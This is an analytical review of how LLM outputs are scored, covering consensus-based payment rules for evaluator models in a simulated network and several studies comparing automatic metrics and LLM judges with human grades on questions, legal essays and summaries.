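Tian and colleagues also simulated payments based on the encoders' scores. In each of 5,000 rounds, their program drew one stored output, took up to three encoders' scores for it and combined them into a *consensus* score. This score determined the pay of the model that wrote the output and the encoders that scored it. Nobody in the simulation could switch models or change a score in response to the payments, so the results show who would earn what, but not how owners would react.

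### The two payment rules

If the consensus $c$ and an evaluator's own score $s$ both run from 0 to 10, the December rules are

$$\text{model's pay} = \alpha\,\frac{c}{10} - \beta\,C$$

$$\text{evaluator's pay} = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{|s-c|}{10}\right) - \beta\,C$$

The cost $C$ is running time, rescaled within each group to be 0 for the fastest member and 1 for the slowest. The weights α and β can differ between the two rules. In January, Tian and colleagues kept the evaluators' rule and added two terms to the models' rule, a penalty when the consensus falls below a threshold and a capped bonus for high scores at low $C$.

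The expression in brackets is the evaluator's closeness to the consensus and does not include the quality of the output. If a correct answer has a consensus score of 3, an evaluator that gives it 9 has a closeness of 0.4, and one that gives it 3 has a closeness of 1.

There is a reasonable case for such a rule, because the network has no correct answers and so can measure agreement but not accuracy. If most evaluators are competent and make independent errors, their average will usually be nearer the truth than a single score. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews experiments in which people forecast better when their pay depended on matching other people's combined estimate than when it did not. However, he considers the evidence for these methods as a whole sparse and weak. Working networks use similar rules. According to *Bittensor Protocol*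 (2025), Bittensor compares its evaluators' scores with a median weighted by each evaluator's financial stake, and evaluators who deviate from the consensus earn less.

The theory is less encouraging. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, showed that paying two people for the closeness of their answers elicits only what they both know. Someone who recognises a woodcock in a photograph may do better to label it "bird", in case the other player doesn't know the species. Similarly, the owner of an evaluator is safer picking an encoder that resembles everybody else's than a better one, which would lose pay whenever it was right and the others were wrong.

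Evaluators can agree without reading the output. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) notes that participants can all submit the same report and each receive the maximum payment. Zhang and colleagues' protocol keeps every score encrypted until enough have arrived, which stops lazy evaluators from copying other scores but doesn't stop a shared habit of always answering 7. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) describes how students who grade each other's essays can agree on grades by looking at length, formatting and grammatical mistakes, which takes far less effort than judging the argument.

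### What the evaluators earned

In December CE-MiniLM earned 0.834 per round, close to the 0.856 of STS-DistilRoBERTa, the best encoder, even though its scores correlated negatively with F1. Tian and colleagues attribute these earnings to its low cost and to the "additional diversity" it brings. Its cost was low, but the payment rule has no term for diversity, and an evaluator that differs from the others earns less.

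A more likely reason is that closeness depends on the level of the scores, which doesn't affect correlation. Suppose the consensus alternates between 6 and 7. An evaluator that gives 7 when the consensus is 6, and 6 when it is 7, has a correlation of −1 with the consensus and a closeness of 0.9. One that always scores two points below the consensus has a correlation of +1 and a closeness of 0.8. A program that always answers 6.5 has a closeness of 0.95. Each evaluator's own score also made up a third of the December consensus, which cut its measured deviation by a third.

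In the January simulation, Tian and colleagues varied the number of evaluators per output. With only one, the consensus is that evaluator's own score, so its closeness to the consensus is always 1, whatever it submits. Average evaluator pay was highest in this case, at 0.935, and fell to 0.808 when all five evaluators scored each output. The paper does not list the weights, but they can be inferred from the 0.935, because α = 1 and β = 0.3 give exactly that figure with the published costs. With these weights, one can estimate what each encoder would have earned if running it had cost nothing.

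| Evaluator | December pay | January pay | January cost | January pay without cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-Paraphrase | not included | 0.910 | 0.020 | 0.916 |
| STS-MiniLM | not included | 0.900 | 0.025 | 0.908 |
| STS-DistilRoBERTa | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.041 | 0.908 |
| CE-MiniLM | 0.834 | 0.890 | 0.000 | 0.890 |
| CE-DeBERTa | 0.544 | 0.496 | 1.000 | 0.796 |

In January, the order of pay matched the order of the encoders' pooled correlations with F1, a point in the rule's favor. But CE-DeBERTa, which tended to score worse answers higher in question answering, lost only about 0.2 for its distance from the consensus, about 0.1 more than each of the other encoders. It lost another 0.3 for being slow, so a fast encoder with the same scores would have earned nearly 0.80. If December used the same weights, CE-DeBERTa's closeness to the consensus that month was 0.844, slightly better than CE-MiniLM's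 0.836.

The latency penalty is rather arbitrary. In December CE-DeBERTa took 5.9 milliseconds per pair and the fastest encoder took 0.9. That five-millisecond difference is trivial next to the second or more that a language model needs to write the output, but the rescaling gives CE-DeBERTa the maximum penalty for it. If the pool had included one very slow evaluator, CE-DeBERTa's penalty would have been small.

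### What the language models earned

| Model | Average F1 (0–1) | Cost | January pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.541 | 0.223 | 0.682 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.519 | 0.194 | 0.675 |
| TinyLlama | 0.205 | 0.000 | 0.630 |
| Qwen2 | 0.165 | 1.000 | 0.341 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.129 | 0.843 | 0.340 |

TinyLlama earned 93% as much as Gemma 2 with less than half its F1, partly because it was the fastest model and so had the lowest cost. Comparing TinyLlama with Qwen2 gives a rough estimate of the effect of cost. Their F1 scores are close, but Qwen2 had the highest cost and earned 0.289 less. If the encoders also scored TinyLlama and Qwen2 about equally, Gemma 2's cost of 0.194 reduced its pay by about 0.194 × 0.289 = 0.06. At the same cost as TinyLlama, Gemma 2 would then have earned about 0.73, or 0.10 more than TinyLlama.

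The two models' F1 scores differ by 0.31. If α was 1 for the models too, paying by F1 would have produced a lead of at least that size at equal cost. The remaining difference of about 0.21 comes from the consensus scores, which were much closer together for the two models than their F1 scores were. By this estimate, the mismatch between the consensus and F1 helped TinyLlama more than three times as much as its speed did. This can happen even when the correlation is high, because an evaluator can rank outputs well but score them within a narrow range, and pay depends on the scores themselves.

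It is unclear whether TinyLlama was overpaid. F1 is a weak measure of correctness when answers vary in length, and GPT-4o-mini's December scores put Gemma only 1.3 points out of ten ahead of TinyLlama. That gap is 0.13 on the payment scale, much closer to the consensus gap than to the F1 gap. Human ratings of the two models' outputs would show which gap is right.

### The mean and the median with an inverted scorer

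The simple mean gives every evaluator the same influence, even one that gives good answers low scores and bad answers high ones. The median takes the middle score instead. With three evaluators, the median for a clearly good answer stays high if one of them scores backwards, but becomes low if two do.

| Case | Scores for a good output | Scores for a poor output | Lead of the good output, by mean | Lead, by median |
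|---|---|---|---|---|
| One inverted | 9, 8, 1 | 3, 2, 9 | 1.3 | 5 |
| Two inverted | 9, 2, 1 | 3, 8, 9 | −2.7 | −6 |

With one inverted evaluator, the median barely changes and still separates the two outputs clearly, while the mean leaves them only 1.3 points apart. With two, both rules rank the poor output higher, and the median does so by a wider margin because it follows the majority even when the majority is wrong. The payments to evaluators are then wrong too. The median gives the good output in the second row a consensus of 2, so the only evaluator that scored it sensibly has a closeness of 0.3, while the inverted ones have 1 and 0.9.

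One of the five encoders in the January pool was inverted, which is a favourable case for the median. Tian and colleagues combined all five scores for each output and correlated the result with F1. They also tried a *trimmed mean*, which here drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the other three.

| Score | Questions | Summaries | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.742 | 0.514 | 0.581 |
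| Trimmed mean | 0.844 | 0.545 | 0.725 |
| Median | 0.865 | 0.542 | 0.748 |
| Best single encoder | 0.877 | 0.576 | 0.754 |

Using the median instead of the mean avoids most of the loss in quality, but it never does better than the best encoder alone. On summaries the choice of rule hardly matters, because CE-DeBERTa's scores there were nearly unrelated to F1 rather than inverted. The figures also make the simulated network look slightly better than it should, since by default it used only three evaluators per output. With three scores, the trimmed mean and the median are the same.

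Three of the five encoders were bi-encoders trained on similarity, so the median was usually one of their scores or close to one. This works when they are right, but if all three give a correct answer a low score because it is long, the median will be low too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds a similar problem with LLM judges, whose shared errors make their agreement look like stronger evidence than it is.

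Tian and colleagues also tried a weighted mean that adjusts how much each evaluator counts. An evaluator gains weight when its score is within five points of the consensus and loses weight otherwise, which is a very lenient test on a ten-point scale. CE-DeBERTa was off by 2.1 points on average, so it would normally have gained weight. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that many weights rise to their maximum, after which the weighted mean hardly differs from the simple one, and that the evaluators helped form the consensus used to judge them.

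### More ingredients in the score

In March, Tian and colleagues tried to improve the score itself by combining six components, which they call dimensions. By default, similarity to the reference had a weight of 0.25 and structure (length, format and repetition) had 0.20. An entailment-style alignment score, agreement among evaluators, and a prior for the model that wrote the output had 0.15 each, and a prior for that model's cost-efficiency had 0.10. Both priors are fixed ratings taken from earlier benchmarks.

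| Version of the composite | Correlation with F1, all outputs |
|---|---|
| All six dimensions, default weights | 0.513 |
| All six, equal weights | 0.447 |
| Without the priors | 0.341 |
| Without alignment | 0.677 |
| Without agreement | 0.626 |
| Without alignment and agreement | 0.760 |
| Similarity only | 0.733 |

The full composite did much worse than similarity alone because two of its components, alignment and agreement, correlated negatively with F1 (−0.437 and −0.384). Both correlations may well be negative because the same inverted encoder entered the composite twice, once through each component. If alignment came from CE-DeBERTa or a similar model, it was inverted on questions for the same reason CE-DeBERTa was. If CE-DeBERTa was also among the evaluators whose agreement counted, an exact copy of the reference would get a very high score from the bi-encoders and a very low one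 from CE-DeBERTa, so the best answers by F1 would show the most disagreement.

Dropping both dimensions raised the correlation to 0.760. The whole gain came from questions, where the correlation rose from 0.742 to 0.893, while on summaries it fell from 0.443 to 0.438. Over all outputs, the correlation is only 0.006 above that of the best single encoder, and by Spearman's coefficient it is 0.006 below.

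Tian and colleagues chose which dimensions to drop by their correlation with F1, then measured the improvement by correlation with F1 on the same 2,000 outputs. Overfitting is probably minor, because they removed only two dimensions and had plenty of data. Using F1 for both steps is a bigger problem. If F1 penalises long correct answers, removing dimensions that favour long answers will improve the correlation whether or not the new score is better at recognising correct answers. A proper test would use answers that people had marked right or wrong.

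The priors contributed heavily to the default composite, but they are the same for every output of a given model, so they can't separate its good answers from its bad ones. They also depend on which model the network believes an owner is running, so an owner who secretly ran a cheaper model would still be rewarded for the expensive one's priors.

The June results, on 300 outputs, show the same pattern. The composite's correlation with F1 was 0.380 with the reference-based dimensions and 0.645 without them, although one of the dimensions removed, similarity to the reference, had a correlation of 0.647 on its own. Tian and colleagues emphasise that the version without references matches the best encoder that uses them. But their trained DeBERTa judge, which is part of that version, had a correlation of 0.747 on its own, so combining it with the other scores lowered the correlation. One of those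 scores, query relevance, was negatively correlated with F1.

The same paper tests a *cascade*, which starts with the cheapest dimensions and continues to the expensive ones only if the result is uncertain. Stopping at the first stage, which uses only the two priors and the structure score, gave a correlation with F1 of 0.509. With a larger budget, 84% of outputs went on to full evaluation, and the correlation fell to 0.472. The network could therefore have tracked F1 better by using the model's name and the answer's form than by paying for the full evaluation.

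### Recalibrating the weights

Dropping dimensions by hand requires someone to notice which ones are bad. In June, Tian and colleagues let the network adjust the weights as it ran. In 5% of rounds it received a reference-based quality score, and a gradient method shifted the weights to bring the composite score closer to it. The weight on similarity grew to 4.7 times its initial value, and those on alignment and agreement shrank to 0.37 and 0.25 times theirs. Yet the language models' average pay fell from 0.5326 to 0.5186. All seven recalibrated versions paid less than the original.

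Tian and colleagues explain that the payments follow the consensus and not the ground-truth proxy, so bringing the weights closer to the proxy need not raise pay. This is true, but the outputs were also the same in every version, so average pay could change only if the scores became more or less generous. A network that gave every output a 10 would have the highest average pay. F1 averages only 3.15 out of 10 on these outputs, so a score that moves towards it will probably fall. In January, Tian and colleagues treated higher pay under simulated score manipulation as inflation and not as better quality, and the same reasoning applies here. It would be more useful to test whether better outputs earned more than worse ones after recalibration.

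The learned weights for the trained judge, query relevance and a consistency score all ended at exactly 0.601. This would happen if all three returned the same default value in every round. The paper reports that the judge returned a default score in the cascade when its model wasn't loaded, so the recalibration may never have used the judge's real scores.

The network could also use the trusted scores to pay evaluators directly. This is called *spot-checking*, which *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) defines as rewarding people by comparing their reports with the ground truth on a small fraction of tasks. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown studied a version that pays a fixed amount for all unchecked tasks. They proved that honest effort is then each participant's best choice, whatever the others do. They also proved that this version needs fewer checks than a large class of schemes that also compare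 participants with each other. Lehmann likewise recommends comparing reports with the truth whenever it is available.

If the network checked 5% of outputs against a trusted score, it would need to multiply the reward for closeness to that score by 20 on those outputs to keep the average incentive the same. An inverted encoder would then lose pay even if most of the others were inverted too. The evaluators must not know which outputs the network will check, and the trusted score must measure quality. If the trusted score were F1, owners would earn the most by installing encoders that prefer short answers.

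## Grading answers to questions, with and without a correct answer to hand

Tian and colleagues had no human grades for their answers, but several other teams have collected human grades. Grading is easiest for an LLM judge when a short answer comes with a short reference answer, because the judge only has to decide whether the two mean the same thing.

### Exact match, F1 and three judges against human labels

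Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, tested this case on four datasets in which a model reads a passage and answers a question about it. Quoref's questions are about whom or what a passage refers to, DROP's need counting and arithmetic, and those in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA need facts from several places. Eight open models from the Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and Llama families answered the questions. Ho and colleagues drew 50 questions from each dataset and threw out 39 of the 200 because the reference answer was wrong. They then labelled all eight models' answers to the other 161 questions as correct or incorrect, for a total of 1,288 answers.

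Three LLMs then judged the same answers. Each received the question, the reference, the answer, the passage and six worked examples. The table gives Pearson correlations with the human labels, computed separately for each answering model and then averaged.

| Scorer | Average correlation | Range over answering models |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 | 0.126 to 0.331 |
| Token F1, cut at 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.244 to 0.628 |
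| Mistral 7B as judge | 0.65 | 0.592 to 0.715 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.75 | 0.549 to 0.876 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B as judge | 0.85 | 0.723 to 0.945 |

If half of the answers are correct and a scorer errs equally often in both directions, it agrees with the labels on a fraction (1 + r)/2 of the answers, where r is the correlation between its scores and the labels. A correlation of 0.85 then means agreement on 92.5% of answers, and 0.40 means 70%.

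F1 needs a cut-off above which an answer counts as correct. The average correlation falls to 0.24 with a cut-off of 0.8 and rises to 0.45 with a cut-off of 0.3, the lowest Ho and colleagues tried. The best cut-off may be even lower, because long correct answers can have an F1 below 0.3. Checking whether the answer contains the reference would have been a fairer comparison with the judges, although it would wrongly accept "fewer than 40,000" when the reference is "40,000".

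The figure for exact match is probably too low as well. It leaves out Llama 3.1 70B because none of that model's labelled answers matched the reference exactly, and a correlation can't be calculated when every score is the same. Ho and colleagues attribute the lack of matches to additions such as "93.5%" for "93.5". But over the full question sets, the model matched exactly on 61% of Quoref questions and 34% of DROP questions, so a random sample should have contained dozens of exact matches. Perhaps the labelled sample came from questions on which the model had failed exact match, or the calculation differed.

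A rough calculation shows what exact match would achieve on an ordinary sample. If every exact match is a correct answer, $e$ is the share of exact matches and $c$ the share of correct answers, the correlation between the two labels is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{e\,(1-c)}{c\,(1-e)}}$$

Based on the verdicts of Qwen 2.5 72B, the best of the three judges, $c$ for Llama 3.1 70B is 0.89 on Quoref and 0.83 on DROP. With these values, exact match would reach correlations of 0.43 on Quoref and 0.32 on DROP. For Gemma 2 27B, the same calculation gives correlations of 0.59 and 0.52. Exact match would still have a lower correlation than a good judge, but the gap would be smaller than the published average suggests.

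Exact match errors also differ from model to model, which can reverse a comparison. On DROP, Gemma 2 9B has an exact match of 40.4% and Qwen 2 72B has 13.9%. All three judges put Qwen 2 72B ahead, and one of them, Qwen 2.5 72B, scores it at 78% and Gemma 2 9B at 70%. For this pair, exact match mostly measured which model gave answers without extra words.

### Job titles and single labels

The best judge did better on some kinds of answer than on others. Each question contributed eight answers, so the number of questions behind each correlation is the number of answers divided by eight.

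| Answer type | Labelled answers | Questions | Correlation of Qwen 2.5 72B with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 16 | 2 | 1.000 |
| Number | 336 | 42 | 0.899 |
| Name | 464 | 58 | 0.862 |
| Other text | 160 | 20 | 0.862 |
| Place | 240 | 30 | 0.771 |
| Job | 72 | 9 | 0.352 |

The perfect score on dates is based on two questions, so it means very little. The low score on jobs is based on only nine questions, but the examples that Ho and colleagues print make it believable. One question asks which profession two people shared. The reference answer is "actor", and a model answered "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer". In another example, the reference lists three occupations and the model named one. The human label was "incorrect" for both answers, but the judge marked both "correct". Answers about jobs are often lists, and the labelling instructions don't specify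 whether a list that is too long or too short is wrong.

Two of the paper's authors labelled the answers and could discuss doubtful cases, but each answer received only one label. It is therefore unknown how often a second person would have disagreed, or how close 0.85 comes to the highest correlation these labels allow. At least one label is debatable. A model was asked what a man's job at a school was, and it answered that he was the band director. The reference answer was "teaches and conducts", and the human label was "incorrect". Many people would accept the model's answer, as the judge did.

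Removing the passage from the prompt modestly raised the correlations of all three judges, to 0.76, 0.82 and 0.91. Ho and colleagues suspect that the task is too simple for the extra text to help. The passage may even hurt, since a judge that has it can start answering the question when it only needs to compare two phrases.

Giving a judge a reference answer also seems to limit how much it favours its own answers. Ho and colleagues counted how often a model accepted its own inexact answer while all six other judges rejected it. This happened with 5.8% of Llama 3.1 8B's inexact answers, which is not negligible, but with less than 1% of those from the three other models they tested.

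### From trained matchers to lists and local facts

Researchers tried to replace exact match well before LLM judges became common. Ho and colleagues recount that Risch and colleagues used encoders for this, and that Bulian and colleagues followed in 2022 with BEM (BERT Matching), a small model trained to decide whether two answers to a question are equivalent. BEM agreed with human judgments better than exact match or F1 did. Such matchers take little compute and give repeatable results, but they learn from labelled pairs of answers, so their accuracy on a new kind of answer is uncertain. A developer can adapt an LLM judge by rewriting its prompt.

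*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) extended reference-based judging to 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items, such as the songs by one singer that were nominated for a certain award. A program first pairs each item in the model's list with the most similar item in the reference list, by word overlap. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, then marks each pair as correct or incorrect, and unpaired items count as wrong. The program uses these marks to compute an F1 score for the whole list. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had found that judgments of a whole list at once agreed poorly with people's.

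Human graders marked 3,313 list items in 571 answers from three models to about 200 questions. The judge's F1 scores had a correlation of 0.965 with the human F1 scores. This is much higher than the 0.85 Ho and colleagues found, but it is easier to agree on F1 scores than on single verdicts. Each F1 combines several verdicts, so a wrong pass and a wrong fail in the same list can cancel out. Both F1 scores also depend on the same list lengths, so a model that names two of ten items gets a low score from the judge and the humans, however they mark those two. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human marks on single items would be a better comparison with the 0.85.

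Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025), in *CUS-QA*, asked questions, some of them about a photograph, on facts that are well known in Czechia, Slovakia or Ukraine but little known elsewhere. Two native speakers marked each answer, and it counted as correct only if both accepted it. The table gives correlations with these marks for the text questions. System-level figures are Spearman correlations, and answer-level figures are a version of the Pearson correlation for yes-or-no labels.

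| Scorer | Across systems | Across answers |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (word sequences) | 0.833 | 0.477 |
| chrF (character sequences) | 0.867 | 0.594 |
| BLEURT (encoder trained on human ratings) | 0.883 | 0.552 |
| M-Prometheus as judge | 0.950 | 0.707 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.950 | 0.790 |

The average counts of right and wrong verdicts help explain the gap between the two columns. Of every 99 text answers, Llama 3.3 70B correctly passed 29 and failed 61, but wrongly passed 5 and failed 4. Its sensitivity is 29/33 = 0.88 and its specificity is 61/66 = 0.92. The two kinds of error almost cancel, so the judge passes 34 answers where people pass 33. Since the best model was often 15 to 20 points ahead of the others, an error of one point in the average rarely changes the order.

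The system-level figures are also less precise than they appear. Each is an average of six correlations, one for each country and language, and each correlation covers only about five models. With five models, swapping two neighbours lowers Spearman's coefficient from 1 to 0.9, so a perfect order in three settings and one such swap in each of the other three would average 0.95. The small number of models is also a reason for caution about an alarming result on photograph questions, where BERTScore, which compares texts through the vectors of their individual tokens, had a system-level correlation of −0.27. When there is no relation, a coefficient over five models has a standard error of about 0.5, so even the average of six could easily be this far below zero by chance.

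Two people marked every answer, so the judge can be compared with a second human. The judge's kappa with the human marks, calculated from the counts above, is 0.80. The two annotators' kappa with each other averaged 0.87 on text questions. The judge was therefore a little less reliable than another native speaker would have been, even though it was given the reference answer.

### Legal answers, where word overlap beats sentence vectors

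Word overlap did fairly well on these questions because most answers are names. It did even better on German law exams, where one would expect it to fail. The solutions are essays, roughly 700 to 2,400 words long when language models write them. For each of 15 cases, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, took one solution by a person, one by a person with AI help and one by a language model. Three reviewers graded each solution without knowing who had written it. Over all 45 solutions, the correlations with the average human grade were 0.70 for BLEU, 0.68 for ROUGE and 0.72 for METEOR, another overlap metric. Sentence-embedding similarity, the type of score a bi-encoder gives, reached only 0.32. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, reached 0.76.

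The judge's lead over METEOR, 0.76 to 0.72, is far too small to be meaningful with 45 solutions. The 95% interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.86 for the judge and from about 0.54 to 0.84 for METEOR. The gap between overlap and sentence embeddings is more convincing, although Nagl and colleagues say their numbers show the direction of a difference and not its exact size.

The paper attributes the success of word overlap to the form of the task. A German case solution follows a fixed scheme: name the rule, define its elements, apply them to the facts, state the result. Good solutions cite the same statutes and use the same technical terms as the reference. Length also contributes, because a very short solution can't share many words with a long reference. Controlling for length weakened the correlations but did not remove them.

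It is less clear why sentence embeddings did so badly. An encoder reduces the whole essay to one vector, and all solutions to a case discuss the same facts, so sound and unsound ones may get similar vectors. On a second set of 581 published exams, the average similarity to the reference ranged only from 0.715 to 0.780 across twelve models, while the average METEOR score ranged from 0.073 to 0.224. Many sentence encoders also cut off long inputs, so the score may reflect only the opening of each essay.

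Not all embedding scores have this weakness, and it doesn't affect every use. MoverScore, which compares texts through vectors of single words, did about as well as the overlap metrics. BERTScore was the best automatic metric for ranking whole models on the published exams, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97. However, that correlation is with the LLM judge's ranking, because people graded only the 45 solutions.

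These results rule out a general ranking of scorer types. Risch and colleagues' bi-encoder beat F1 on SQuAD answers, but on the law exams a sentence encoder did much worse than word overlap.

| Study | Answers | Best overlap metric | Best LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | short, from a passage | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Libovický and colleagues | short, mostly names | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Nagl and colleagues | legal essays | 0.72 | 0.76 |

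The LLM judge ranks first each time, but its lead shrinks from 0.45 to 0.04. Word-overlap scoring works when correct answers have to use the reference's words, but becomes unreliable when models can phrase them freely. A developer could find out which case applies by having people mark a hundred answers and comparing their marks with the overlap scores.

### Taking the reference away

All of these judges had a correct answer to look at. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how judges do without one. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full solutions, spending about an hour on each question and its solution. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used set of test conversations. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three people marked each of the 1,200 answers, counting an answer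 as wrong if it contained any error. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers without a clear verdict and asked five of the six models to judge the rest.

The human marks showed whether each judge had answered a given question correctly itself, which mattered a great deal. The next table gives Cohen's kappa with the human marks for questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, so that a correct answer written by a model was also available.

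| Reference in the prompt | All | Judge's own answer was right | Judge's own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's solution | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o's correct answer | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Solution to another question | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Solution edited to be wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Without a reference, agreement is 0.56 on questions the judge got right and 0.22 on those it got wrong. Some of this 0.34 drop may come from the questions themselves, since hard questions tend to have answers that are hard to mark. The first row gives an idea of how much, because agreement there still drops by 0.17, half as much, with the expert's solution in the prompt. Adding that solution raises agreement by 0.18 on questions the judge got right and by 0.35 on those it got wrong.

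Whether the reference is correct seems to matter more than who wrote it. GPT-4o's correct answers helped nearly as much as the experts' solutions, and the difference is within the margins of error (0.06 to 0.09). A correct reference can also make up for a weaker judge. Qwen 2.5 7B with the experts' solutions could grade better than GPT-4o without them, although it answered only 46% of the finance questions correctly, compared with 68% for GPT-4o.

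A wrong reference lowers agreement (kappa) most when the judge could have answered the question correctly itself, from 0.56 to 0.22. A judge that always followed a wrong reference would mark nearly every answer incorrect, including all the correct ones, so its kappa would be close to 0. The observed 0.22 means that the judges sometimes overruled the reference.

When no correct answer is available, a common remedy is to have the judge write its own reference first, but this fails on questions the judge cannot answer, which is where it needs a reference. On questions GPT-4o could not answer, its kappa for picking the correct answer from a pair fell from 0.86 to 0.16 when its own answer served as the reference.

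### Pairs of answers from one model

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) found a similar link between answering and judging in *JudgeBench*, using models that are now old. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming several times each, and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. This gave 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer in much the same style. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped, and had to prefer the correct answer without contradicting itself.

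GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with one that asked it to write its own answer first. Tan and colleagues are too harsh in describing this as little or no better than guessing. The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, and one that guessed at random each time would be right both times in only 25% of pairs. One that always chose the first answer would score 0%. A guessing judge would score 50% only if it kept to its guess when the order changed. Still, GPT-4o is a poor grader, because it was wrong or inconsistent on more than four pairs in ten. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it replies, scored 70.6%, 76.6% and 80.9% at its low, medium and high settings.

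Tan and colleagues also had four models answer the questions directly.

| Model | Answers correctly | Judges correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% |

The marks that Krumdick and colleagues collected show, question by question, that a model is more likely to misjudge answers to questions it fails itself. The close match in Tan and colleagues' averages does not prove this, and the match does not hold in every subject. In mathematics, GPT-4o judged 75% of pairs correctly but answered only 59% of the questions correctly, perhaps because a faulty step is visible once it is written down. In programming, it answered 74% of the questions correctly but judged only 60% of the pairs correctly.

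LLM judges are especially poor at detecting errors in their own answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% as a judge on Tan and colleagues' first set of answer pairs, but 44.8% on a second set built from its own answers. GPT-4o's score fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%.

There is less evidence on this point for current judges. Norman and colleagues (2026) ran 21 judges from nine providers, including the best models of April 2026, on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and a third benchmark. On MT-Bench, correcting for chance lowered every judge's agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points. If both verdicts are equally common, kappa (agreement corrected for chance) equals $2p_o - 1$, where $p_o$ is raw agreement, so a drop of that size corresponds to raw agreement of 59% to 67% and a kappa of 0.18 to 0.34. But MT-Bench records which answer people preferred, and people disagree about that, so low agreement there does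 not necessarily mean that new judges fail to recognise correct answers. Repeating the experiment of Krumdick and colleagues with 2026 models, on questions those models get wrong, would test this directly.

### Why comparing is easier than solving

With a reference answer, the judge doesn't have to work out the solution itself, as one of the finance questions shows. Abigail leases telephones for two years from April 1, 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of March in both 2024 and 2025. How does the lease affect her accounts for 2023? According to the expert's solution, an accounting rule for low-value items lets her spread the $21,000 total evenly over the two years, at $10,500 a year. The nine months in 2023 come to $7,875. She has already paid $3,000, so she records the remaining $4,875 as owed.

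With this solution in the prompt, a judge mainly needs to check whether an answer gives $7,875 and $4,875. Without it, the judge has to supply the rule, determine that it applies to telephones, and count the months from April to December. If it misses one of these steps, it may accept a confidently explained answer of $10,500.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's results show that comparing answers with a reference can be much easier than producing them. Qwen 3.5 4B, a small model, reached an F1 of only 5.1% when answering the list questions from memory without extended reasoning. As a judge with the reference lists and with reasoning, it ranked one model's 9,045 answers almost exactly as the far larger GPT-OSS-120B did (Spearman 0.972). It could hardly have done so by knowing the answers. However, the two judges were compared with each other and not with people, so the comparison would miss errors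 that both make.

When a judge without a reference can't answer a question, its scores become biased as well as noisier. Suppose it gets a question wrong and then compares ten answers with its own. Four are correct, three repeat the judge's mistake and three make other mistakes. Strict comparison passes the three that share the mistake and fails the other seven, including all four correct answers. Running the judge again would probably give the same result. Models that make the same mistakes as the judge gain the most from this. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.16 with its own answers as references is low but positive, so real judges don't compare this strictly.

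A reference answer helps less when correct answers can differ from it. In the law exams, GPT-5.4-mini had an expert's solution for every case, yet its grades correlated at only 0.64 with the human grades on solutions written by language models. Nagl and colleagues report that it diverged from the reviewers partly where a solution reached its result by a different route from the reference. They also tested whether a judge could replace a reviewer, by counting how many of the five reviewers it matched or beat at agreeing with the others. GPT-5.4-mini matched or beat three of the five on human-written solutions but none on model-written ones, where the other five judges, also 2026 models, did worse too. These counts are very uncertain because there were so few solutions, but they fit the idea that a judge relies on resemblance to the reference.

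Reference answers also have to be correct, and many are not. MT-Bench came with reference answers written by GPT-4, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they checked had a wrong result or faulty reasoning. The 39 questions that Ho and colleagues threw out came from established datasets and made up almost a fifth of their sample. Their correlation of 0.85 therefore applies to a judge with cleaned references. The same judge run on the original datasets will mark some correct answers wrong. At least two people checked every ListQA answer after its author had written it, and an audit of 481 questions found errors in only 1.7%. Such checking is expensive, but it is needed only once per question, while the human marking it replaces has to be repeated for every new model.

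## Rating summaries: from SummEval to summaries written by current models

Summaries are harder to score than short answers because two editors summarizing the same article will pick different facts and word them differently. Researchers therefore check summary scores mainly against human ratings, and many use the ratings in SummEval.

### SummEval and its raters

SummEval (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2021) contains 100 news articles from CNN/DailyMail, each with summaries by 16 systems that were state of the art between 2017 and 2019. Three experts and five crowd workers rated all 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria: *coherence* (whether the sentences fit together), *consistency* (whether the article supports every statement), *fluency* (whether each sentence is well written) and *relevance* (whether the summary picks out the main points).

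A summary can do well on some criteria and badly on others. Haldar and Hockenmaier give the example of a summary of an article about a 14-year-old footballer whom Manchester City want to sign. The summary leaves out Manchester City and ends with the boy attracting interest "from Barcelona to Barcelona". It scores 5 for consistency, 4 for fluency and 3 for both coherence and relevance. Any single quality score for it depends on how much weight each criterion gets.

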